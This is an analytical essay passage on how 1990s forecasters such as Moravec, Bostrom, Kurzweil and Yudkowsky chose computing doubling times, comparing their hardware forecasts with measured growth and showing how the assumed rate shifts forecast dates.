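His published dates are up to two years later than his inputs imply, probably because of rounding. With either set of dates, supercomputers passed both thresholds within the range. Measured from his starting machine, the fastest supercomputer's speed doubled about every fourteen months until June 2005, and about every fifteen months over the whole period to June 2018. Both rates fall between the two he assumed.

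It helped that he forecast the speed of the fastest machine in the world, whatever its price. He allowed up to ten more years before artificial intelligence researchers would have computers that fast. He also noted that extra money could do little in the short run. The US government had ordered a computer twice as fast as his starting machine for work on nuclear weapons, and it cost $94 million.

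Bostrom trusted Moore's law for only "the next fifteen years" or so, until about 2012. After that, he thought past growth would no longer be a good reason to expect more, though he didn't predict that growth would stop. Forecasters would have to consider what was physically possible, which shows what people could build but not when. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its limit around 2007 and thought engineers would get past it with new materials, stacked layers of circuits or many processors working in parallel. He also warned that spending on chip research, which had grown for years, would eventually have to level off.

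By this standard, he had good grounds for the range of 2004 to 2008 but not for 2015 to 2024, which falls entirely after 2012. He worded his conclusion, that the hardware would probably exist by 2025, as if both ranges were equally sound. The hardware did exist by then, even though clock rates had stalled by 2005.

In a postscript from August 2000, Bostrom thought hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning a machine, Blue Gene, that would exceed 10^15 operations a second around 2005. By his October 2005 postscript, the actual machine, Blue Gene/L, ran at 2.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of the planned speed. It had still passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed. Bostrom noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in artificial intelligence.

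### Kurzweil's quadrupling

Kurzweil assumed a much faster rate. In his 1992 essay he described Moore's law as a doubling of both speed and density every eighteen months, so that the same money buys a computer with twice the speed and twice the memory. A neural computer, built to imitate networks of neurons, has many elements that work at once. Kurzweil reasoned that twice as many elements, each twice as fast, would do four times as much work. The machine's power would therefore quadruple every eighteen months, which means it would double every nine months and grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years.

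He started from the Ricoh RN100, a neural computer that processed 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times slower than his estimate of the brain. At his rate, a personal neural computer would close that gap in about twenty years, by 2012. Memory, which doubled only once every eighteen months, would match the brain's 10^14 stored values in 2019. The 2019 date implies a starting capacity of about 400 million values, which is closer to the hard disk of a 1992 personal computer than to its main memory.

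The multiplication is valid for a perfectly parallel machine, but only if the speed of each element really doubles every eighteen months. Kurzweil took that figure from the speed of whole computers, which already benefits from their having more components, and then counted the components again. The speed of a single element follows the clock rate, and clock rates doubled about every 29.5 months between 1985 and 2002. With components doubling every 24 months, the two rates combine as follows:

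1/24 + 1/29.5 ≈ 1/13.2

A parallel machine of that period should thus have doubled in power about every thirteen months. Over twenty years, it would gain about 300,000-fold, compared with 100 million-fold if it doubled every nine months. Nordhaus's figures also suggest a doubling time longer than nine months. Computing per dollar doubled every eleven months between 1985 and 1995, a rate that already includes faster components, more components and lower prices.

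Kurzweil also cited Ricoh, which had just announced a version of its computer twelve times as fast as the one from two years earlier. This is a doubling every seven months, faster than even his rule, but it comes from two models of one product at the start of its development.

In 2012 Nvidia's GTX 680, a $499 graphics card, ran at about 3 trillion operations a second, 6,500 times slower than Kurzweil had forecast for a personal machine. Even Titan, the fastest supercomputer that November, was slightly slower than his forecast, at 1.76 × 10^16 operations a second.

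In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil lengthened the doubling time for neural computing to twelve months. He kept his estimate of the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and moved the date when computers would match it to 2020. The RTX 3080, a graphics card released that year, was about 170 times too slow, even in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals

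Yudkowsky asked what happens to the doubling time once the machines themselves do the research. In November 1996 he posted a short argument to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. Computer power doubles every two years. If the researchers are computers, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years of work as the researchers experience it. When their speed has doubled, they do two years' work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals add up to

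2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

The total after each of the first four terms is 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and each new term halves the remaining distance to 4. The sum is always twice the first interval, so computer power "goes to infinity" four years after the machines match human researchers. Lorrey (1996), replying on the list, objected that the correct doubling time was eighteen months, which would make the total three years.

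Later versions of the argument gave different dates for human-equivalent computers. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes one that puts them "at around 2035". A 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), still opens with the question of what follows if computing speeds double every two years. But the passage that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied from the essay gives the date as 2021, based on "the current doubling time" and an estimate of the brain's processing power, without stating either number. A shorter doubling time alone could explain the difference. At two years each, 18.5 doublings fit between 1998 and 2035, and the same number fit between 1998 and 2021 if each takes about fifteen months.

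In 1996, the economist Robin Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would double every two subjective years.

Chess gives some support to the first. By Moravec's account, the best programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could explore. That is about 80 points per doubling if better programming contributed nothing, and fewer if it helped. A player rated 80 points above an opponent can expect to score a little over 60%. A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) finds the same pattern from the 1980s onwards, with ratings rising linearly while computing power grew exponentially. It is unknown whether research ability would also rise in equal steps as speed doubles, but if it did, each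 doubling would shorten the next interval by less than half.

Hanson developed his second objection in September 1998, in a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He took Yudkowsky to mean that the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the thinking devoted to the problem, either by all of humanity or by people who develop hardware. Hardware doubling times had not shrunk in proportion to the world's population, which had tripled since 1930, or to the number of hardware researchers over the previous fifty years. Hanson did not expect that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

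This evidence concerns more researchers rather than faster ones, and a thousand people cannot always do in a day what one person does in three years. But the infinite result also requires every part of the work to speed up. If six months of each two-year cycle go on building factories and testing chips, and faster thinking cannot shorten them, the intervals are 2 years, 1.25, 0.875 and so on. They never drop below six months, so growth is much faster than before but still exponential.

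Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, saw no reason to expect more than that. Engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next, and this had so far produced steady exponential growth. Kurzweil later reached a similar result with a simple model in *SingularityisNear Appendix*. If the speed of computation is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that speed, both grow exponentially. Speed reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's argument, only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising with speed.

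Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified extending an eighteen-month doubling time forever, or assuming that machines would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. He still considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He gave up the four-year figure but still claimed that progress would become explosive, which he supported with analogies to other kinds of positive feedback and no measured rate.

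Yudkowsky later moved closer to Hanson on one point. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he guesses that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen if Intel's engineers had to work with much older computers, or seventeen if they could use much more advanced ones, because computing power is not what limits their work. This applies to computers used as tools, and he still thought that machines that did the research themselves would be different.

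By 2021 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 4.4 × 10^17 operations a second, several times Bostrom's higher estimate for the brain. Computer doubling times did not shrink in the years that followed. This is consistent with both Hanson's argument and Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky expected doubling times to shrink only once machines could do the research, and speed alone does not make them able to do it.

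### Hardware and software

The forecasters knew the obvious objection to all these dates, that a fast computer is not necessarily intelligent, and they had quite different ideas about how the software would come about.

Moravec argued that machine intelligence would advance with the hardware. Critics pointed to decades of slow progress in artificial intelligence, and he answered that researchers had been stuck with the same computing power. Computing became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research groups moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing $10,000, so a typical program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the available power doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs could read printed text well once they had around 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared at around 100 MIPS.

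This history is good evidence that slow computers had held the field back. It is weaker evidence that programs with human abilities would appear soon after computers became fast enough, because reading print and following a road are narrow tasks that researchers already knew how to approach. In an exchange with commentators on his paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. He expected programs to acquire this knowledge by learning. Factories would train them on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the result into every robot. Companies now develop neural networks in much this way.

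Bostrom made a separate forecast for the software, guessing that within about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to imitate them on a computer. He called this "a wild guess", but he had reasons to think there might not be much to find out. The cortex looks similar all over, and one region can take over the work of another. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles sound, that part became sensitive to visual features. This suggested to Bostrom that a few general learning rules produce most of the brain's abilities, so researchers would not have to copy a separate design for each one.

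Bostrom was partly right about learning but mostly wrong about the method. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, but researchers trained them with backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. Bostrom had written that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". Engineers have since used it on networks with hundreds of billions of connections. In 2008 he added that he had only set out the case for superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50% likely.

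Kurzweil wrote that the organization of a neural computer mattered at least as much as its speed and memory, and that the machine would then have to learn, as people do for decades. He hoped to work out the organization by scanning brains and copying their pattern of connections. But he set no date for this, so his dates of 2012 and 2019 apply only to hardware.

Yudkowsky was the most confident about software. In 1998 he wrote that, given a computer as powerful as the brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a greater-than-human intelligence within five years. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, was much less sure. In the same discussion, he ranked a failure to get beyond existing software engineering as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden transition.

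By 2021 Yudkowsky had come to reject the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and others, he argues that the arrival of human-level intelligence depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
- how much researchers know about intelligence
- how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge

Forecasters can extrapolate how much computing power will be available, but not how much human-level intelligence will need. Programmers could need less power than a brain uses if they understood intelligence well, and might need far more if they didn't. A chip can carry out a billion sequential steps per second and a neuron only a few hundred at most, so a good design for a chip need not resemble a brain.

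The argument is a sound criticism of anyone who treats a hardware date as the date of intelligent machines, but it is less fair to Moravec. In the dialogue he predicts human-level intelligence for about 2010, but *Mind Children* gave that year only for a $10 million supercomputer and put the $1,000 version twenty years later. The dialogue also says he was nearly right about when supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations a second, which it dates to 2008. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, and the first machine a hundred times as fast appeared in 2008.

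## Why did a two-year assumption differ from the measured rate?

The choice of period made the most difference. In the late 1990s, a forecaster could get a doubling time of one year, about 1.6 years or more than two years from nearly the same records of computing per dollar, depending on which years the estimate covered. Some forecasters may also have applied the rate for components on a chip to speed. Others started from a fast rate and then allowed for growth to level off.

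### A rate for components applied to speed

Yudkowsky's two-year doubling time for computer power is the same as Moore's 1975 figure for components, so he may have applied the rate for components to computer power. Two years was about right for components. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a 2002 critique of the law's popular versions, Tuomi gives 2,250 transistors for Intel's first processor in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000, which works out to a doubling every 2.04 years.

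Speed doubled in less than two years because clock rates rose as well, but this explains only a small part of the gap between the two-year assumption and Nordhaus's figures. In the SPEC record, speed doubled every twenty months, which gives a 66-fold gain over ten years, twice the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years. On Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar rose almost 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995, more than 50 times the gain from a two-year doubling.

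Writers often made the opposite mistake and applied the eighteen-month doubling time to component counts. Tuomi found this error in the industry's 2001 road map and in a physics article whose own graph showed transistor counts doubling every 26 months. If the counts had doubled every eighteen months from 1971, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, 35 times its actual number.

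Tuomi also doubted that anyone could have got eighteen months by combining component counts with clock rates. People were already using the figure in the 1980s, he argued, when clock rates were rising slowly. But his own data give almost the right answer. The clock rates of personal computers rose about fourfold in the first decade he covers, which is a doubling every 60 months. Adding that rate to Moore's 24 months for components gives

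1/60 + 1/24 ≈ 1/17

or a doubling every seventeen months. Whether performance really grew that fast is another matter. Tuomi fitted a curve to Intel's published MIPS ratings and got a doubling time of slightly over three years. That is probably too long for the fastest chips, because he included the cheap and low-power versions of each processor.

### The choice of period

According to Moravec, computing power doubled every two years from the Second World War until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every twelve months in the late 1990s. He took these rates from his chart of 150 computers, which shows how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 to 1997. The two-year rate agrees with the millionfold gain he reported for 1940 to 1980, which is twenty doublings in forty years. Before that, mechanical calculators had improved a thousandfold in forty years, doubling every four years.

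He thought progress had sped up because microcomputers had reached the consumer market and increased competition, and because engineers were designing new computers using the previous generation of machines. The time needed to bring a new generation to market had fallen from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months.

The averages below combine his rates, assuming that the twelve-month doubling began in 1990.

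| Years included | Average doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1990–1998 | 1.0 year |
| 1980–1998 | 1.2 years |
| 1940–1998 | 1.7 years |
| 1940–1980 | 2.0 years |
| 1900–1998 | 2.2 years |

Averaging over the whole electronic era therefore gives a doubling time shorter than two years. To get two years, a forecaster had to end the data in 1980 or extend it back to include mechanical calculators. The first seems likelier, since forecasters who learned a two-year figure in the 1970s could easily have kept using it after growth sped up.

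Nordhaus's data broadly support Moravec's figures for the later decades. Nordhaus's rate is much faster for 1985 to 1995 than for the decade before. Applying each rate to its half of the 1980s gives an average doubling time of seventeen months, close to Moravec's eighteen. For 1995 to 2006, Nordhaus's doubling time is fourteen months, slightly longer than Moravec's twelve.

However, someone who consulted the economics literature in 1990 would have found good support for a two-year assumption. Price studies from the 1980s estimated how the price of a computer of fixed quality changed from year to year. Two that Tuomi cites found that personal computer prices, measured this way, fell by 30% a year from 1981 to 1987 and by 28% a year from 1982 to 1988, which means they halved every 23 to 25 months.

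### Gray's three curves

Jim Gray drew a similar picture in his lecture for the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of the system. He saw three growth curves:

- from 1890 to 1960, a doubling every seven years
- from 1955 to 1985, a doubling every 2.3 years
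- since 1985, a doubling every year

Moravec was one of his sources, so the two accounts are not independent. The last two curves together show 13 doublings in the thirty years to 1985 and 14 in the next fourteen years, an average of one every 1.6 years over the whole period. A forecaster could have used the same graph to defend any of these rates.

| Period used | Doubling time | Gain in 10 years | Gain from 1999 to 2026 |
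|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1985 | 2.3 years | 20 | 3,400 |
| 1955–1999 | 1.6 years | 71 | 99,000 |
| 1985–1999 | 1.0 year | 1,024 | 134 million |

Computing per dollar grew about 35,000-fold from 1999 to 2026, based on the measured rates from Nordhaus and Epoch AI given earlier. The projection from the long average was closest, within a factor of three. The projection from the 1985–1999 slope was too high by a factor of almost 4,000, and the one from the older slope was too low by a factor of ten.

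Part of the yearly doubling may have come from software. Later in the lecture, Gray says that the performance and price-performance of large servers had doubled every year since 1985, with hardware improving 60% a year and software 40%. (Compounding the two gives 124% a year, so he was either rounding or adding the percentages.) By those figures, hardware alone doubled about every eighteen months.

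In his graph, however, he attributes the yearly doubling to denser chips and uses a measure that excludes software. The difference may come from the kind of system, because the later passage refers to machines that process transactions and sort data, and better programs speed up both tasks. Anyone who applied those machines' one-year figure to hardware would have counted the software gains too.

The measurement period matters much less for the fastest supercomputers. Denning (2017) puts their improvement at twelve orders of magnitude between 1965 and 2015, a doubling roughly every 1.3 years, which matches the average on the TOP500 list since 1993. A forecaster using the long-run average for supercomputers would have assumed a doubling time of about sixteen months.

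### Were doubling times still shrinking?

Kurzweil thought doubling times would keep falling. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end. He concluded that "the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially."

The doubling time for the early twentieth century is poorly supported because estimates differ. Kurzweil gave three years, Moravec's thousandfold gain implies four, and Gray gave seven. The later shift from two years to one has better support, but it happened mostly in the 1980s and does not establish a steady acceleration over a hundred years.

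Kurzweil also pointed out that the first MIPS per $1,000 had taken ninety years, while the industry was now adding another every day. Steady doubling could produce that daily gain without the growth rate increasing. If $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990 and the amount then doubled every year, it would reach about 530 MIPS in 1999 and be growing by 1 MIPS a day.

Tuomi objected to the idea of a regular trend. He argued that each extension of Moore's law beyond component counts, to processors, whole computers and prices, needed its own evidence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who cites Moore for the speed or price of a computer.

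Even transistor counts grew unevenly. Tuomi found that the number on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 386 appeared and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Some of this variation reflects where Intel put the cache memory. In 1998, one version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and another released a couple of months later had 19 million, because Intel had moved the cache onto the chip. Tuomi was right that short periods give erratic rates, but the average doubling time over 29 years was almost exactly two years.

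His case against the price trend rests on a mistake. He took the annual fall in the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers from a study by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, then converted it into a halving time as if a 41% fall were the same as 41% growth. A price that falls by 41% is 59% of what it was, so a dollar buys 1/0.59, or 1.69, times as much, which is 69% growth.

| Period | Annual fall in price | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
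|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |

Tuomi concluded that the cost of computing had not halved every eighteen months in any of these periods. With the arithmetic corrected, it halved in slightly less than eighteen months in the late 1990s, and the halving time shrank throughout, as expected under Kurzweil's view.

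Other price data that Tuomi cites don't show the same acceleration. In one study, PC prices fell only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, which halves them every 45 months. The decline in memory chip prices slowed from 41% a year in the late 1970s to 19% a year from 1986 to 1996, so their halving time rose from 16 months to about 39. The measured rate therefore depended on the product and on how economists adjusted for quality.

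Kurzweil replied by comparing a quarter-MIPS computer he had used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. If Tuomi were right, he wrote, neither had ever existed. If the first cost $3 million and he bought the second around 2003, computing per dollar rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years. Speed alone rose 4,000-fold, doubling every three years.

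The comparison is good evidence of rapid growth, but two machines are not enough to tell whether the growth rate changed between them. Kurzweil also accused Tuomi of treating progress as linear, but Tuomi had not done so. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, attributes the dispute largely to the word "exponential". Tuomi used it for growth at a constant rate, and Kurzweil used it much more loosely.

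### A statistical test

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether growth rates had been constant. They took six measures from a database by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee: storage per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculations per second, and the cost version of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that set a new record, in order to trace the best available technology.

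They fitted a curve that can bend away from steady growth:

log y(t) = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and slope. As λ approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes the straight line α + βt, so the doubling time is constant. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same number of months every year. For all six measures, λ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected constant exponential growth.

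This supports Kurzweil's claim that growth had sped up, but not his explanation of how. A doubling time that shrinks steadily must eventually reach zero, making performance infinite, so that curve has to fail at some point. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, and a simpler one that switches once between two constant rates. After a penalty for extra parameters, the single-switch curve did better than the steadily shrinking doubling time on five of six measures, while Kurzweil's version did worse than the shrinking doubling time on four. The differences were too small to settle which curve was right.

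The choice between these curves matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a single break implies that the new rate will continue, while the other two curves imply that doubling times will keep shrinking. Nagy and colleagues warned that a curve that fits past data well may predict badly. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a trend. His remark applies to Gray's three curves and to Moravec's three rates.

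*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that individual technologies improve at roughly constant yearly rates, and it cites Koh and Magee among its evidence. This may still be compatible with growth rates that rise over the long run. If each new technology improves at a constant but faster rate than the one it replaces, growth in calculating speed will accelerate even though each technology's own rate stays constant.

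Data since 2000 are evidence against continued acceleration. Kurzweil put the doubling time for computing power at two years in the mid-twentieth century and one year at its end, which means the growth rate doubled in fifty years. If that trend had continued, computing power would have been doubling every eight or nine months by 2025. Instead, computing per dollar for AI chips was doubling about every 1.7 years, and general-purpose processors were improving much more slowly. Memory had slowed too. Rieber notes that capacity per DRAM chip doubled only every two years from 1998 and then took four years to double between 2006 and 2010.

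### Expecting growth to level off

A forecaster could accept the one-year rate and still use a slower one for a distant date. If computing doubles every year for ten years and every three years for the next forty, it doubles about 23 times in fifty years, or once every 2.1 years on average. A constant two-year assumption would give nearly the same number of doublings.

Few of the forecasters who used two years said they were allowing for a slowdown. Coffee calculated a similar rate from the speeds of two chips, and Yudkowsky expected growth to accelerate. Bell and Gray did allow for a slowdown in their safe figure, but it used an average doubling time of three years.

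Forecasters could draw on 1996 articles in scientific magazines and newspapers suggesting that progress in electronics might end within a decade. New chip plants cost nearly a billion dollars, and chip features would soon be as small as the wavelength of the light used to print them. Electrons would leak through such small transistors, wires would crowd out the components, and heat was increasing.

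Moravec dismissed these worries because engineers had made similar predictions in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres across. They had warned about the wavelength of light, heat, and memory errors caused by radiation. Companies then spent heavily on solutions that already existed in laboratories, and progress sped up. He expected the same to happen again, as transistors that exploit quantum effects gradually replaced conventional ones and perhaps sped up progress further.

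Past false alarms were a good reason to doubt any particular date for the end of progress, but a weaker reason to assume that the fastest rate on record would last thirty years. Heat stopped clock rates from rising by about 2005, close to the date in the 1996 warnings, although transistor counts kept growing. Moravec also expected memory chips with tens of billions of bits within about a decade, but the largest ordinary chips held about 4 billion in 2010.

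Kurzweil gave a more general answer in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He accepted that each technology eventually levels off, and put the limit for flat chips ten to fifteen years away. But he argued that the approaching limit leads people to find a replacement, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, so the overall trend continues. This explains why growth can outlast any one technology, but a replacement may arrive late or improve more slowly. After clock rates stalled, computing per dollar grew more slowly for at least fifteen years.

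Sceptics could also be too cautious. Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) noted that the industry had plans for only two or three more generations of chips, enough for perhaps a 100-fold increase in computing power. At the measured rates, computing power per dollar had increased more than 100-fold by about 2020 and roughly 900-fold by 2026.

Tuomi thought the limits would be economic. The chip industry had grown quickly because new uses, from calculators to the internet, kept creating demand, and he expected fast growth to become harder as computing took up a larger share of the economy. He wrote that exponential growth in general "usually ends when it starts to matter." He gave no date for a slowdown and no slower rate that a forecaster could have used.

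### When a slower rate was reasonable

For a forecast of about ten years, the case for assuming a slower rate was weak. Computing per dollar rose about 800-fold from 1995 to 2006. A one-year doubling time would have predicted a 2,048-fold rise, too high by a factor of 2.6, while a two-year doubling time would have predicted a 45-fold rise, too low by a factor of 18. The one-year assumption remained closer to the measured gain until about 2010.

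After that, two years was the better assumption. By 2026 its estimate was too low by a factor of about nine, while the one-year estimate was too high by a factor of about 5,000. Rik Blok began tracking the prices of computer parts in the 1990s to see whether performance really doubled every year or two. In a later note on his page *Trends in Computing (2011)*, he describes a "dramatic slowdown" in the data he had collected up to 2021.

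Forecasters in the 1990s could not have known when growth would slow, but they had some reasons to expect that it would. The fastest rates were measured over only ten or fifteen years, a short basis for forecasting thirty or fifty. Some recent gains also came from changes that might not continue, such as shortening the delay between laboratory disks and products or putting more chips in each supercomputer. Assuming a slower rate made sense for forecasts that depended on such gains or on clock rates continuing to rise.

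Using one slow rate from the start was still a crude way to be cautious, because it made the forecast less accurate in the early years. A better method, based on Gray's lecture, would start with the "several more years" of yearly doubling that he thought were in sight, then switch to the slower rate from his curve for 1955 to 1985. Five more years of yearly doubling from 1999, followed by a doubling every 2.3 years, would give a 24,000-fold gain by 2026. Seven years would give a 53,000-fold gain. The measured gain, about 35,000-fold, lies between the two.

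## How far does the choice of doubling time move a long-range date?

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of two years instead of one doubles the wait for every target. That delays Bostrom's earlier date by six years, his later one by sixteen and Moravec's by about twenty. Errors in estimating the brain's computing power, or how much a buyer will spend, can move the dates just as far. A thousandfold error in either shifts a date by ten doublings, which take ten to twenty years at the usual rates.

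### The waiting-time formula

For a doubling time of T years, setting the growth formula Q₀ × 2^(t/T) equal to the target and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

waiting time = T × log₂(target / present)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed, n. A forecaster can get either factor wrong:

- An error of ΔT in the doubling time moves the date by n × ΔT.
- An error of Δn in the number of doublings moves it by T × Δn.

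The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the target. Assuming two years instead of eighteen months adds half a year per doubling, or three years for a 64-fold gain and ten years for a millionfold one. Misjudging the target by a given factor shifts the date by the same number of doublings however far away the target is, but each doubling takes longer if growth is slow, so the same mistake shifts the date by more years.

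### Bostrom's dates at three rates

The table repeats the dates calculated earlier from Bostrom's starting machine of December 1997 and adds dates for a two-year doubling time, which he regarded as outdated.

| Target (operations per second) | Doublings | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years | Bostrom's printed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 | 2015 and 2024 |

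At two years, the dates fall about five and twelve years after supercomputers actually reached these speeds.

Three of the printed dates are later than those the formula gives, perhaps because Bostrom rounded up to whole doublings. Seven doublings of eighteen months each would end in mid-2008. Seventeen would end in late 2014 if each took one year, and in mid-2023 if each took eighteen months.

In a note, Bostrom says that if his higher estimate of the brain's computing power were ten times too low, correcting it would add "three to five years". That agrees with the formula, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. With a two-year doubling time, the same error would add nearly seven years.

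### Moravec's starting value

Moravec's target was 100 million MIPS for $1,000. The last entry in the table of machines published with his paper is a 1997 Gateway G6-200 personal computer, which cost $2,950 and ran at 350 MIPS, or 119 MIPS per $1,000. This is a better starting value than the most prominent one in the paper, 500 MIPS in 1998, which is the power available to a single artificial intelligence program regardless of the computer's cost. The Gateway also had 64 megabytes of memory, or about 22 per $1,000, compared with his memory target of 100 million megabytes.

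| Starting value | Doublings | 1 year | 18 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MIPS, 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 119 MIPS per $1,000, 1997 | 19.7 | 2017 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 22 megabytes per $1,000, 1997 | 22.1 | 2019 | 2030 | 2041 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by almost twenty years, compared with about one year at the fastest rate and three at the slowest for the wrong starting value.

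For speed, only the eighteen-month column gives a date in the 2020s, the decade Moravec predicted. That decade implies a doubling time of 14–20 months starting from a 1997 personal computer, and only slightly longer, 15–22 months, starting from 500 MIPS.

Moravec later allowed for slower growth. In a 2009 article quoted by Grace (2015) for AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of artificial intelligence, he estimated a home computer's speed at about 10,000 MIPS and expected the gap to close in 20 or 30 years. The gap was then 13.3 doublings, so the implied doubling time was 18 to 27 months, with two years near the middle of the range.

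### A petabyte on one drive

The same method works for storage. The largest 3.5-inch drive of 1998 held 18 gigabytes, and a petabyte (a million gigabytes) is 15.8 doublings from that. A petabyte drive would arrive in about 2014 if capacity doubled every year, 2022 if it doubled every eighteen months, or 2030 if it doubled every two years. Starting from an ordinary drive of the time, which held less, would delay these dates by one doubling time for each halving of the starting capacity.

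The date based on a two-year doubling time is also much too early. The largest drive of 2026 holds 44 terabytes, 4.5 doublings short of a petabyte. At the average pace since 1998, a doubling every 2.5 years, a petabyte drive would arrive in about 2037. If capacity grows 8% a year, as Seagate's plans for 2027 imply, each doubling would take nine years and the drive would arrive in about 2067.

### Errors in the brain estimate, the budget and the starting price

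Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's speed are ten doublings apart, but AI Impacts found published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 floating-point operations per second, a range of 53 doublings.

The 1998 comments on Moravec's paper by Anders Sandberg, who later wrote a study of brain emulation with Bostrom, show how such differences arise. Sandberg first scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of by volume, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. But his method gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure.

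Sandberg also tried a different method:

- The cortex has 30 billion cells in columns of about 100, which he took as roughly 10^8 columns.
- Each column connects to about 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links.
- At 100 signals a second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS.

This is a hundred times Moravec's figure. The rounding matters too, because 30 billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8, and using that number of columns would make the result nine times as high, which is another three doublings. Moravec replied that counting signals was a poor way to measure computation, since the arrangement of the neurons affects how much useful work each signal does.

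The assumed budget affects the date just as much. Grace expected somebody to build a humanlike machine by the time it cost $1 million, because a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and lasts three years should be worth about that much. Her threshold is a thousand times Moravec's, which brings the date forward by ten doublings, or about twelve years at the rate she used. At a two-year doubling time, it would be twenty years.

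Moravec made a similar calculation when Hanson asked whether the field would progress faster if a few researchers had all the computers. He answered that giving 1% of research groups the equipment of the other 99% would provide them with a hundred times the power, which was worth "about a seven year advantage". He later modeled a thousand researchers, each with a 100-MIPS workstation in year 1. With power doubling yearly, they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20 (strictly year 21, since the count starts at year 1). If ten researchers have the whole budget, their machines are fast enough in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do all the necessary trial and error.

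He preferred to wait for cheaper computers, because computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially with time. This argument is strongest when doubling times are short. If power doubled every two years, the same hundredfold budget would save thirteen years instead of seven.

Mistakes about current prices are usually smaller. In 2015 AI Impacts put the lowest price of hardware at about $3 for a billion floating-point operations per second. It later added a note that, according to other data, the price had been below $1 since 2008, though the measurements are not fully comparable. A threefold error equals 1.6 doublings. Even a correct average can differ from the best price. Epoch AI reports that Google's TPU v6e chip offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025, a difference of 1.4 doublings.

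Changing the type of hardware can have a much bigger effect. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, guessed that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the chess power of Deep Blue, which Moravec had rated at 3 million MIPS. If those chips could do other work equally well, they would provide about 4,200 times as much power per dollar as the Gateway, or about twelve doublings. But Clemmensen had not built the machine, and Moravec replied that the advantage of special hardware "may be fleeting".

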